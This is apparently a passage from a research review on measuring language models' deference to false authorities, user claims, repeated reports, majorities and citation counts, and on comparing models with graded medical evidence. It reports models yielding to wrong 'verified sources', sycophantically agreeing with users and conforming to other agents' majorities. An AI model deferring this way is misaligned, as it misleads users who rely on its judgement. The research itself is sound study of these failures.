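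DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost only 3 points in mathematics, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, lost 27. But R1 got 94% right without the false authority and V3 only 60%, so R1 may have lost less accuracy because it was more confident in its answers. In history, where their starting scores were similar, R1 lost 17 points and V3 lost 18. The reasoning version of Llama lost more in history than the ordinary version. Small differences here mean little, because one model's accuracy on unaltered questions in the same subject differed by 20 points between two of the experiments.

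### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Language models often agree with whatever the user believes, which researchers call sycophancy, and developers train models to resist it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) gives evidence that deference to outside sources is at least partly separate from sycophancy.

They tested eight models on trivia questions. In one version of the prompt, a note stated that according to "the verified source" the answer was X, where X was wrong. In another, the user claimed to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" that the answer was X. The table shows how much each note increased the share of wrong answers on the same 1,024 questions, in percentage points:

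| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok and GPT-5.4 resisted the user almost completely but still followed the source, which a test for sycophancy alone would have missed. In Qwen3.5-27B, the user had 85% as much effect as the source, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both. Gemini resisted both, so a model can avoid deferring to a false source.

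The two notes differ in confidence as well as speaker. "Verified" suggests that someone has checked the answer, while "pretty sure" leaves room for doubt, so a careful reader would also give the source more weight. Kumar and Chopra tested five open-weight models, varying only the wording of the source note, and found that a hedged suggestion had the least effect and a verified source the most. Part of the gap in the table could therefore come from the strength of the claim. A cleaner comparison would have the source and the user make equally confident claims with the same record of accuracy.

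Kumar and Chopra also looked for a separation inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers subtracted the average activations for prompts with no endorsement from the average for prompts with a wrong source. The result is a direction, a pattern of changes that accompanies the source note. They found a direction for the user note in the same way. They then removed one direction at a time while the model ran and measured the change in how often it gave the endorsed wrong answer, in percentage points:

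| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source in prompt | Wrong user in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing a direction mainly affected responses to the matching note. If deferring to a source and agreeing with a user were the same process, removing either direction should have reduced both. The separation was weaker in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. The method could not separate the two in OLMo-2, and the directions it found in Gemma-4 had no reliable effect on answers.

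The source and user directions are also nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly represent that there is an endorsement and that a small remaining part represents who made it, though they acknowledge that they did not isolate the shared part. In a second experiment, which supports this idea, they shifted the activations for the source note towards the pattern for the user note without changing the text. This removed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two notes' effects in three models, and the opposite shift made the models follow the user more.

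These results matter for developers who want to correct one habit without affecting the other. A standard method for reducing sycophancy lowered agreement with a wrong source by only 3 to 17 points. Removing a direction built from source endorsements worked better in some models, cutting the share of wrong answers in Qwen3.5 from 42.7% to 5.2%. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source, and a model that ignored every source would have done just as well on this measure. Scores on two general tests did not change detectably, but those tests don't require a model to use sources.

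### Inside three small models

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) traced the effect of endorsing a wrong answer through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It used medical exam questions and the same four ranks as *Who Endorsed It?*, with which it shares two authors. On questions the models had answered correctly without help, a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma, while endorsements from lower ranks reduced it less.

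The researchers converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the answers, a technique called the logit lens. The endorsement made little difference in the early layers. The physician's answer became more probable than the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen, and remained so in later layers. These layers are roughly where the change becomes visible, but it may begin earlier.

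Joswin and colleagues then tested whether the model's activations still contained the right answer. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the letter of the correct answer from activations on prompts without an endorsement, and then applied them to prompts with one. On questions where Gemma had switched to the physician's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the endorsement erases the model's knowledge of the right answer.

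The result does not support such a strong claim. When a model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the one it is about to choose, so a probe could learn to detect the model's choice instead of its knowledge. Such a probe would output the physician's letter whenever the model switched to it, and its accuracy would fall below chance even if the model's medical knowledge were intact.

One of the study's examples also counts against erasure. When Gemma wrote out its reasoning about a patient with untreated diabetes, it worked out that the bicarbonate in his urine should be low, with or without the physician's endorsement. With the endorsement, it then chose the option in which bicarbonate was high, so it still had the knowledge but didn't use it to choose. In another example, the reasoning itself changed. Qwen had correctly linked a newborn's caramel-like smell to maple syrup urine disease,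 but after the physician endorsed a different answer, it attributed the smell to phenylketonuria, another metabolic disease. Authority can apparently affect either the reasoning or the step from reasoning to answer.

The studies seem to disagree about whether a model has a general direction for authority. For each question, Joswin and colleagues took the difference between the model's activations with and without the physician's endorsement. Adding that difference to the activations for the same question without an endorsement reproduced 63% to 82% of the switches in answer. Adding the average difference over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random change, and they conclude that no simple direction could correct the problem. Kumar and Chopra, however, changed many answers with an average direction.

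This may be because the researchers measured the activations in different places. Joswin and colleagues measured them at the end of the prompt, at a layer where the model had already switched to the physician's answer. The difference for a single question therefore includes information about the new answer, such as B instead of C, which cancels out when averaged over questions with different answers. Kumar and Chopra mostly measured at the endorsement itself, where a signal about who is speaking is more likely to be the same from question to question.

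Mammen and colleagues also found an average direction without naming anyone's rank. They wrote correct answers in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, and subtracted the average activations for the student's answers from those for the professor's. Removing this direction brought models' accuracy back towards normal after a physician endorsed a wrong answer, and adding it made low-ranking people more persuasive. This suggests that an expert's title and an expert's style affect a model partly through the same activations, which is another reason to write all test items in the same register. But the professor's answers were more precise as well as more formal, so the direction may represent something broader than expertise.

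Wording can also determine whether rank matters. Joswin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Keyu Wang and colleagues (2026) in which users stated their own level of expertise, and the level changed the results by no more than 4.4%. Those users gave general levels such as "beginner", often in an unrelated subject, whereas the physician was a third party with a recognized title in the right field. A result for one kind of authority may therefore not hold for another.

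### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence in claims on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Anthropic says it might provide more specific guidance, such as advice on weighing search results of differing reliability.

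The constitution allows a great deal of deference to official bodies, but it rules out treating a body's position as decisive whatever the other evidence shows. Such a position is often good evidence, because many specialists have usually examined the question first. The constitution doesn't say how strong the other evidence must be to outweigh the official position, which the formula for weighing an expert would supply.

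OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. It includes default behaviours for honesty and factuality (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A prompt in which a "verified source" gives the wrong answer contains such a premise, so Kumar and Chopra's test is also relevant to OpenAI's aims.

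Neither aim is to resist authority as often as possible. To test Anthropic's aim, a researcher could have an official body take a position on an invented drug, then vary whether the position is correct and how strong the evidence against it is. A model that always sided with the body would fail when the body was wrong and the evidence against it was strong, and one that always sided against it would fail when the body was right and the contrary evidence was a single patient's story.

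## Testing for deference to popularity, majorities and repetition

A claim can gain weight because many people make it. This is reasonable if they reached it independently, but much less so if they copied one another. Popularity bias means giving a claim or source more weight for being widely followed, cited or repeated than that fact warrants. A test for it therefore has to start from how much weight agreement deserves.

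### What agreement is worth

Suppose a neurologist who is right 60% of the time reports that Quenavil works better than Dorsenil. This report multiplies the odds of that claim by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Four more neurologists of the same reliability then agree. If each studied different patients and their errors are independent, the five reports multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If the other four only repeated the first, the five reports still multiply the odds by only 1.5.

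| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Decibans | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent reports, each right 60% of the time | 7.6 | 8.8 | 88% |
| One such report and four copies | 1.5 | 1.8 | 60% |
| One report from a source that is right 90% of the time | 9 | 9.5 | 90% |

People who repeat an observer's claim can add evidence if they would have caught a mistake in it. When five statisticians each reanalyse the same trial and agree, an arithmetic error is unlikely, but their reanalysis cannot remove bias caused by broken blinding. Printing the same text five times in a prompt adds no evidence.

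A citation or follower count is useful evidence to the extent that it differs between true and false claims. If 30% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones passed 1,000 citations, passing that mark would multiply the odds that a paper is sound by 1.5, the same factor as for one weak neurologist. The count would usually be weaker evidence for someone who has read the paper, because some of the citations reflect merits the reader has already taken into account.

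Many real reports fall between independence and copying. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for measurements with normally distributed errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then *k* reports are worth

> *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, five reports are worth about 2.3.

Yes-or-no reports need a different calculation. Shao and colleagues model a source that may be wrong and several people who may each misreport what it said, so that any one report is right 65% of the time. If the correlation between reports is 0.3, a second agreeing report counts as 0.53 of an independent report and a third as 0.18. At a correlation of 0.6, they count as 0.24 and 0.03. Further reports soon add almost nothing, because they can only establish what the source said. At a correlation of 0.3, the source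 is right about 75% of the time, so however many people repeat it, their reports can't multiply the odds that the claim is true by more than 3.

### Five versions of one test

The items on Quenavil and Dorsenil need little change. The prompt says that each neurologist is right 60% of the time, and one of them favours Quenavil. The researcher measures the weight of that report, then compares it with these versions:

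- four more neurologists agree, each after studying different patients;
- four more agree, and the prompt says they are passing on the first one's report;
- four more agree, and the prompt does not say how they know;
- the first report appears five times;
- the report appears once, with a note that 5,000 people follow its author.

Irrelevant text keeps the prompts equally long. The first version should outweigh the second by about 7 decibans, and the second and fourth should weigh the same as a single report. The third has no exact answer, because it depends on how likely the neurologists are to have copied one another. For the last, the researcher should also present the number as something meaningless, as Schuster and colleagues did when they turned follower counts into article IDs. Changing both the number of voices and their origin would confuse two effects, so *What Counts as Evidence?*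 varied only the origin.

Shared mistakes can show that reports have a common origin even when the prompt doesn't include it. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes a method that uses shared false values to detect copying between databases. Suppose two reports each get 10% of details wrong, and each detail can be wrong in ten equally likely ways. Independent reports will make the same mistake about a given detail 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% if one copies the other. A shared mistake therefore favours copying by 100 to 1, whereas a shared correct detail barely favours it. A researcher could put the same odd misspelling of a hospital's name in all five reports and see whether the model gives them less weight.

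### Copies of a news story

Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* reports that in a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9% had a near-copy in another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample left out most of the articles in the collection, including many matching copies.

The researchers then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, with the supporting reports attributed to invented outlets. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted as true:

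| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 0 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 62 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 61 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they had little information to use except the reports. Llama responded to the number of outlets, and phi4 responded to both the number of outlets and repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not accept significantly more claims when given three copies of a report instead of one, but it accepted every claim when the wording differed. Different wording makes independent reporting somewhat more likely, though a copied story can also be reworded.

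Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. Once told that the three reports were copies, it should have accepted 64% of the claims, as it did when given one report. It accepted none and also rejected the true claims, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story.

With ten copies, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 50%, well below their rates with three, so testing only ten copies would underestimate the effect of repetition. Attributing identical texts to Reuters, AP and BBC News lowered phi4's acceptance to 55%. That drop could be sensible, since three rival organizations would not normally publish the same words.

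Software can remove exact copies before the model reads them. In a simulated stream of news, when phi4 saw only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied false claims it accepted fell from 57% to 33%, and it accepted almost as many true claims as before. But the software, which matched runs of words, detected none of the copies that language models had reworded. A second method, which checks whether a later article adds new names and figures, caught 91% of phi4's rewrites but only 17% of real articles that journalists had based on a shared source.

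Rewordings of one argument can even reverse a model's answers more often than several different arguments. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to contentious questions. Paraphrases of a single document reversed 70% to 77% of the answers, while distinct documents reversed 63% to 68%. But when answers did reverse, it took fewer distinct documents (about 1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (about 1.7 to 2.2). When asked which document had most influenced its answer, Llama-3.1-70B named the correct one in only 26% of cases.

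People also believe statements more when they are repeated, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 61 studies that put the effect at half a standard deviation. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Griffin and colleagues in which a model also rated repeated statements as more truthful. Repetition did not significantly change its ratings of how interesting or important the statements were. That model is no longer in use, and *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* found that the effect depends on the model.

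### Two papers from one trial

In medicine, the copies are often legitimate papers. A trial may produce a main report and then several further analyses, which add detail but are not new studies. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) uses the migraine drug erenumab as one example. The STRIVE trial produced a main report and a later analysis, while ARISE was a separate trial.

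Krishna and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the main STRIVE report and asked which of the other two papers came from an independent study. It chose ARISE ten times out of ten. In separate sessions, they asked it to combine the main report with the later STRIVE analysis, and all five times it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. The answers were stable when each prompt was repeated, but three drugs are too few to estimate how common the mistake is.

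In two further cases, GPT-5.5 made the mistake four times out of five without help, but never when the prompt gave trial identifiers and told it to combine evidence from papers on the same trial. It still gave credit to the trials that were independent.

A blunter instruction to count each source once can do harm. Shao and colleagues gave models six yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how reliable and how correlated the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already gave almost exactly the right probabilities. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source should count as 1.70 independent ones, and both models gave them that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.64, and GPT-6 Luna as 0.67. Only the two accurate models reasoned before answering, which may explain much of the difference.

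Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the errors were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, which moved their answers roughly 21 percentage points away from the correct probability. The instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were complete copies and worsened them when the errors were independent. Before adding such a rule, a company should therefore check whether its model overcounts repeated reports and how often its documents are copies.

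### Following a majority

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, a person had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. Many people went along with the actors. Xiao-Chen Zhu and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in 2024, and other researchers followed. These researchers typically gave a model many multiple-choice questions, told it that other participants had all chosen a particular answer, and counted how often it changed its answer.

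*CoBRA* (2025) tests for bandwagon effects by combining Asch's line-length task with a study in which hotel guests reused their towels more often after learning that most earlier guests had. The two should not count as the same bias, because a unanimous group's answer is evidence about the length of a line, while other guests' habits are better evidence of what is normal than of what is true.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models on sentences with a missing word. They first had the models fill in each blank 100 times to find which words the models favoured. The models then chose between a favoured word and a rival, initially with no other participants mentioned, and then after reading that one, two, five or ten others had all picked the rival.

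When the model sometimes used the rival word itself, one other participant raised that word's share of the choices by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. When the model had never used the word, ten participants raised its share by 30 points if it was close in meaning to the favourite, by 24 if it was somewhat related and not at all if it was unrelated. For words the models sometimes used themselves, the increase with ten participants ranged widely between models, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

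These shifts may be reasonable, because several words can fit a blank and other people's choices are relevant to which one is most appropriate. The zero for unrelated words shows that the models did not follow the majority regardless of its answer. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten changed the averages by less than 3 points. Ten people should count for more than five if their choices are independent, but may not if they share the same habits of speech. Some answers had also probably switched completely with five participants.

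Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also found that models adopt a suggested answer more readily when they already considered it likely. This is what the rules of probability require, but the models gave their initial preferences too little weight. In arithmetic, those preferences counted for 20% to 65% of what they should have, measured in log-odds. A test of conformity should therefore include questions the model answers confidently and correctly on its own, where following a majority is harder to justify.

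Deference to majorities matters more as companies run several models together as agents. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to a disagreeing majority ranged from 8% in a small Qwen model to 90% in a Llama model. Giving in is sensible when the only aim is to agree, but it is a weakness when there is a fact to find. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), agents had to choose a shared name for something, with no correct answer. They tended to repeat whichever name was most common in their memory, and larger models did so more strongly.

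A vote does not help if every agent has read the same misleading material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that when agents shared a feed, more than half still accepted a rumour, both under majority voting and when a judge reviewed the original material. Even agents with different documents may not be independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. Agreement among five strong models is therefore weaker evidence than the 7.6 calculation would suggest for equally reliable, independent observers.

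### Popular papers in reference lists

Citations are the usual measure of popularity in scholarship. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 of them against scholarly databases. Among the real references, the median paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model. The median paper in each field had between 50 and 100.

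This gap exaggerates the models' bias. The main prompts asked for work that was "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational", and a human expert would also answer with highly cited papers. The check also favoured famous papers, because a model is more likely to get their details right. Over half of the references that failed the check closely resembled a real publication, and some of those were probably less famous papers whose details the model had garbled.

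Human reference lists are a better comparison. Andres Algaba and colleagues (2025) found that models' lists resemble people's but lean further towards highly cited work. According to the summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026), the models also favoured recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues.

In Naser's audit, a title that only one model produced was real 16.5% of the time, while one that three or more produced was real 95.6% of the time. Models can share errors on a multiple-choice question because there are only a few wrong answers, but there are countless ways to invent a title, so models are unlikely to invent the same one. Agreement is therefore strong evidence that a paper exists, but much weaker evidence that it is good. Choosing references by agreement would also favour famous papers even more.

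Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to choose the best of ten computer science papers supplied in the prompt for each of 250 questions. They kept every title and abstract the same but swapped the author details, venue and citation count between highly cited and little-cited papers. The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations overall, ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

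Some of those changes were probably due to chance, because the models ran on default settings that can give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating the original lists unchanged would show how many. The direction of the changes is more informative. Highly cited papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the original recommendations, but only 32.5% after the swap, so most of their advantage disappeared when they lost their credentials.

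In another version, a paper of middling status was falsely given an elite venue, famous institutions and three to five times as many citations. Models chose these papers 27.1% of the time, against 25.6% expected by chance, so false prestige helped only slightly on average. A pilot with three small models had estimated the weight of each signal at 35% for the venue, 14% for the paper's own citation count and 48% for the authors' h-indices, which are also based on citations.

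Telling the models to judge only the abstract changed their explanations more than their choices, so looking only at the explanations would overstate the instruction's effect. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, while the share of recommendations that changed after the swap fell from 44.2% to 31.4%.

### Judging quality or remembering the title

Naser's prompts contained no citation counts, so the models cannot have been responding to counts shown to them. They may have learned which papers are good, or they may recall famous papers more easily because those papers appear more often in the training text. Naser favours the second explanation, partly because models invented references more often when asked for recent work (74.1%) than for foundational work (55.0%). This difference is good evidence that familiarity affects whether a model gets a reference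 right, but weaker evidence about why it chose that paper.

A model that recommends papers for their popularity and one that recommends them for their quality would usually produce the same list, since good papers tend to be cited more. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs papers whose popularity and quality differ, such as much-cited studies that later failed to replicate and careful studies that few people have noticed. Experts would rate the papers without seeing author names or citation counts. The model would then recommend papers from memory, from a list of titles and abstracts, and from the same list with citation counts added.

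If the weak but famous papers rank high only when the model works from memory, easy recall is the likely reason. If they rise only when the counts appear, the model is using the counts as a cue. If they also rank high on the list without counts, the model may recognize them or find their abstracts convincing. Repeating the test with papers published after the model's training would rule out recognition. Jinadu and colleagues used real titles, so their models could have recognized some famous papers even with false credentials attached.

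He's experiment showed a kind of popularity effect that neither explanation covers. He gave four models real references under invented male or female names, with each paper appearing under both. Several models favoured papers whose authors had the more common gender in the list, most clearly when that gender was male. The names were random, so being in the majority was unrelated to a paper's quality, and the models could not have recognised a paper from its authors' names.

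## Comparing the model with graded medical evidence

Researchers who test how far a model defers to experts or majorities usually have to decide how much deference is right. Medicine is one of the few fields in which specialists have already graded the evidence for many claims and published the grades. Cochrane's reviewers collect the trials on a question and often publish a GRADE rating of how certain the evidence is. Official panels also grade their recommendations on screening and treatment. Because these grades apply to particular claims, a researcher can compare them with a model's confidence in the same claims.

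A grade measures how well the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Later trials sometimes overturn practices that seemed well supported. The models' training data may also include many of the grades.

The most direct comparison would hold one claim fixed, such as that Quenavil prevents more migraines than Dorsenil. It would support that claim with each of the five kinds of evidence in turn, from a systematic review to a patient's story, and measure the model's confidence each time. Five medical studies from 2025 and 2026 each tested part of this, but none tested all five kinds of evidence on the same claim.

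### Stated grades and grades read from activations

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh tested 22 open-weight models in June 2026. The dataset contained 45,134 short clinical claims, of which 20,611 were graded high, moderate, low or very low. Each model processed the claims one at a time, and a probe was trained to predict the grade from the model's activations at the last token. Tayebi Arasteh trained the probes on 14,425 claims and tested them on 3,093 new ones, and also asked the models to state each grade.

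The main measure for the probes was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC for "high" is how often the probe gives a claim graded high a higher score for that grade than it gives a claim with some other grade. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect probe gets 100%. Tayebi Arasteh averaged the AUROC over the four grades. The median across the 22 models was 71.8%, compared with 44.8% for probes trained on shuffled grades.

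The models' own answers were much worse. These are medians over the models that gave usable answers, which excludes six of the 22 when the prompt had no examples:

| | Probe | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 47.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Rank correlation with the actual grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The first row overstates how good the probes are. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had a low grade, so answering "low" every time would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the median probe. The probes had thousands of labelled claims from which they could learn that low was the most common grade, while the models saw at most eight examples. The correlations are a fairer comparison, because always giving the same answer gets no credit.

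A more serious problem is that most of the grades were not published grades. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports. Tayebi Arasteh sorted these by the database's risk-of-bias score and labelled the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. The claims contained only a trial's key findings, so a model might be told that a drug lowered blood pressure, but not whether the trial was blinded or that the label depended on how the trial compared with others in the collection. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether these models can state a real GRADE rating.

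### What the probes had learned

The probes seem to have relied mostly on vocabulary. Tayebi Arasteh trained another classifier using only the words and groups of letters in each claim, and it reached an AUROC of 78.9%, higher than the probe for any of the 22 models. Combining the activations with the word-based scores performed 5.6 points worse than using the words alone. After controlling for what the words could predict, Tayebi Arasteh found a correlation of only 0.11 between the probes' scores and the grades, and it was not statistically significant in any model.

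A claim's wording can predict its grade even if the model doesn't understand evidence. For example, a claim that mentions a placebo probably comes from a blinded trial, which has a lower risk of bias. A classifier that used only length, hedging and rare words scored 11.3 points below the probes, so those features don't fully explain the probes' performance. But the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the best probe, which would be surprising if the probes were detecting an understanding of medicine.

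The probes also failed when the grading framework changed. Tayebi Arasteh used three frameworks, which were Trialstreamer's bands and the grades of two US panels, one on preventive care and one on community health. When the probes were trained on two frameworks and tested on the third, the AUROC fell to 52.0%, about the same as guessing. Results for new medical topics ranged from 38.7% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The high scores were on topics where nearly all the claims came from the same source, so the probe only had to detect the source.

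This failure doesn't settle whether the models have a general sense of evidence strength, because the frameworks measure different things. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives a service a D when it is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. Tayebi Arasteh converted D to "very low" evidence, so a probe that had correctly learned to detect certainty would be marked wrong on these claims. The two panels also contributed only 346 claims, which is very few for training a probe that is then tested on Trialstreamer.

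Tayebi Arasteh also concludes that the models represent evidence strength separately from truth. In a set of claims that balanced the two, the direction for evidence strength predicted truth no better than chance. But the probes distinguished the grades in that set almost perfectly (99.9%), probably because claims with different grades came from different sources. That makes it hard to tell whether the direction represented evidence strength.

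One proposed use is to run a probe alongside a medical model and flag its weakly supported claims for a doctor to check. Probes tested on this task had a median accuracy of 70.6%. Flagging every claim would have been right 72.9% of the time, because most of the claims had low or very low grades. A word-based classifier would give similar results with less computation. Neither method is ready to replace reading the studies.

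### Answering from the studies behind Cochrane reviews

Polzak and colleagues compared models' answers with reviewers' conclusions. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher or lower with one treatment than with another, and the model receives the abstracts or full texts of the studies the reviewers used. The model can answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" or "uncertain effect". An answer is correct if it matches the review's conclusion.

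DeepSeek V3 scored highest of the 24 models, at 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Guessing would score 20%. Medical fine-tuning did not help, and usually lowered the score. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Accuracy rose with the certainty the reviewers had assigned to the evidence. This is partly because "uncertain effect" is often the right answer when evidence is very weak, and every model did badly on questions with that answer. The models tended to confuse "uncertain effect" with "no difference", although the two answers have very different consequences for patients. "No difference" means the studies found the treatments about equal, whereas "uncertain effect" means the studies cannot show which is better.

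One question compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for school contacts of people with COVID-19. The reviewers considered the effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3 had the full text of the study but answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem.

Models could also err by being too sceptical. Another question asked whether a surgical drain changes how often patients develop lymphocysts, which are pockets of lymph fluid. The reviewers pooled two studies and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 correctly described the conflict between the studies but did not try to pool their results, and it answered "uncertain effect". Conflicts cannot explain most of the errors, though, because no model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with only one study.

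Polzak and colleagues also found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review, and 41% when none did. They take this as a sign that models struggle to judge the quality of evidence. However, they counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 itself gave the review's answer when shown only that study. The 41% therefore comes from questions that the model had already got wrong with every study separately. Some of these were probably hard for it whatever the quality of the studies.

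In a second version of the test, the prompt included a table based on the Oxford levels. The models had to summarize each study and assign it a level before answering. They still did worse when the evidence was weaker. The five lowest-scoring models improved, but DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20%.

The table may have helped so little because almost all of the studies were randomized trials. It mainly separates trials from cohort studies and expert opinion, so it gives a model little basis for preferring one trial to another. The reviewers' doubts in the COVID-19 example concerned missing data and imprecision, which GRADE covers in much more detail than the table does. Summarizing each study first could also have removed figures that the better models needed.

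### Citation counts and levels of evidence

A model can also answer a medical question from memory, and its answer may then depend more on how well known the research is than on how good it is. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o write questions from the abstracts of 8,533 Cochrane reviews, with "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence" as the answers. Without seeing the abstracts, GPT-5 got 67.8% right and GPT-4o-mini 60.3%. Wang and Chen checked 100 of the questions and answers by hand and found only 86 fully consistent with the abstract, so even a perfect model would have lost some points.

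GPT-5's accuracy rose from 59.1% for the least-cited reviews to 79.1% for the most-cited. Wang and Chen report that each doubling of a review's citations was associated with roughly 30% higher odds of a correct answer. Their regression implies an increase of 34% if they used base-2 logarithms, but only 22% if they used natural ones.

The prompts contained no citation counts, so the models have probably memorized famous findings better, as Naser suggested for reference lists. Age does not seem to explain the link between citations and accuracy, since accuracy did not rise steadily with the age of the review. But much-cited reviews may also have clearer results. GPT-5 identified 76% of the "yes" answers and only 37% of the "not enough evidence" ones, so its accuracy would rise with citations if much-cited reviews more often find that a treatment works.

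Given the abstract of the review itself, the model correctly answered 79% of the questions it had previously got wrong. With the three most relevant other abstracts from PubMed, it answered only 23% correctly, and with a random abstract, 10%. For these questions, a system's ability to find the review matters more than what the model remembers.

Another part of the study comes closest to testing a full hierarchy. The American Heart Association assigns each of its recommendations a level of evidence, and Wang and Chen asked a model to rate the quality of that evidence from 1 to 5:

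| Level of evidence | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A: several randomized trials or pooled analyses | 4.1–4.2 |
| B: moderate-quality evidence, randomized or not | about 3.9 |
| C: limited data or expert opinion | 3.6–3.8 |

The order is correct, but the range is only about half a point, and the model did not clearly separate randomized from non-randomized evidence within level B. Each level also contains different recommendations. A well-established heart treatment is likely to have both strong trials and a lot of online text about it, so the model could have given high ratings to the recommendations it knew best. Testing the same recommendation with each level of evidence would help show whether the ratings depend on the strength of the evidence or on the model's familiarity with the recommendation.

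These ratings seem to conflict with the chance-level grades that Tayebi Arasteh found, but the tasks were quite different. Wang and Chen used complete recommendations with published grades, which the model may have read in training, while most of Tayebi Arasteh's claims were single findings from trials that few people have discussed.

### False claims in hospital notes and social media posts

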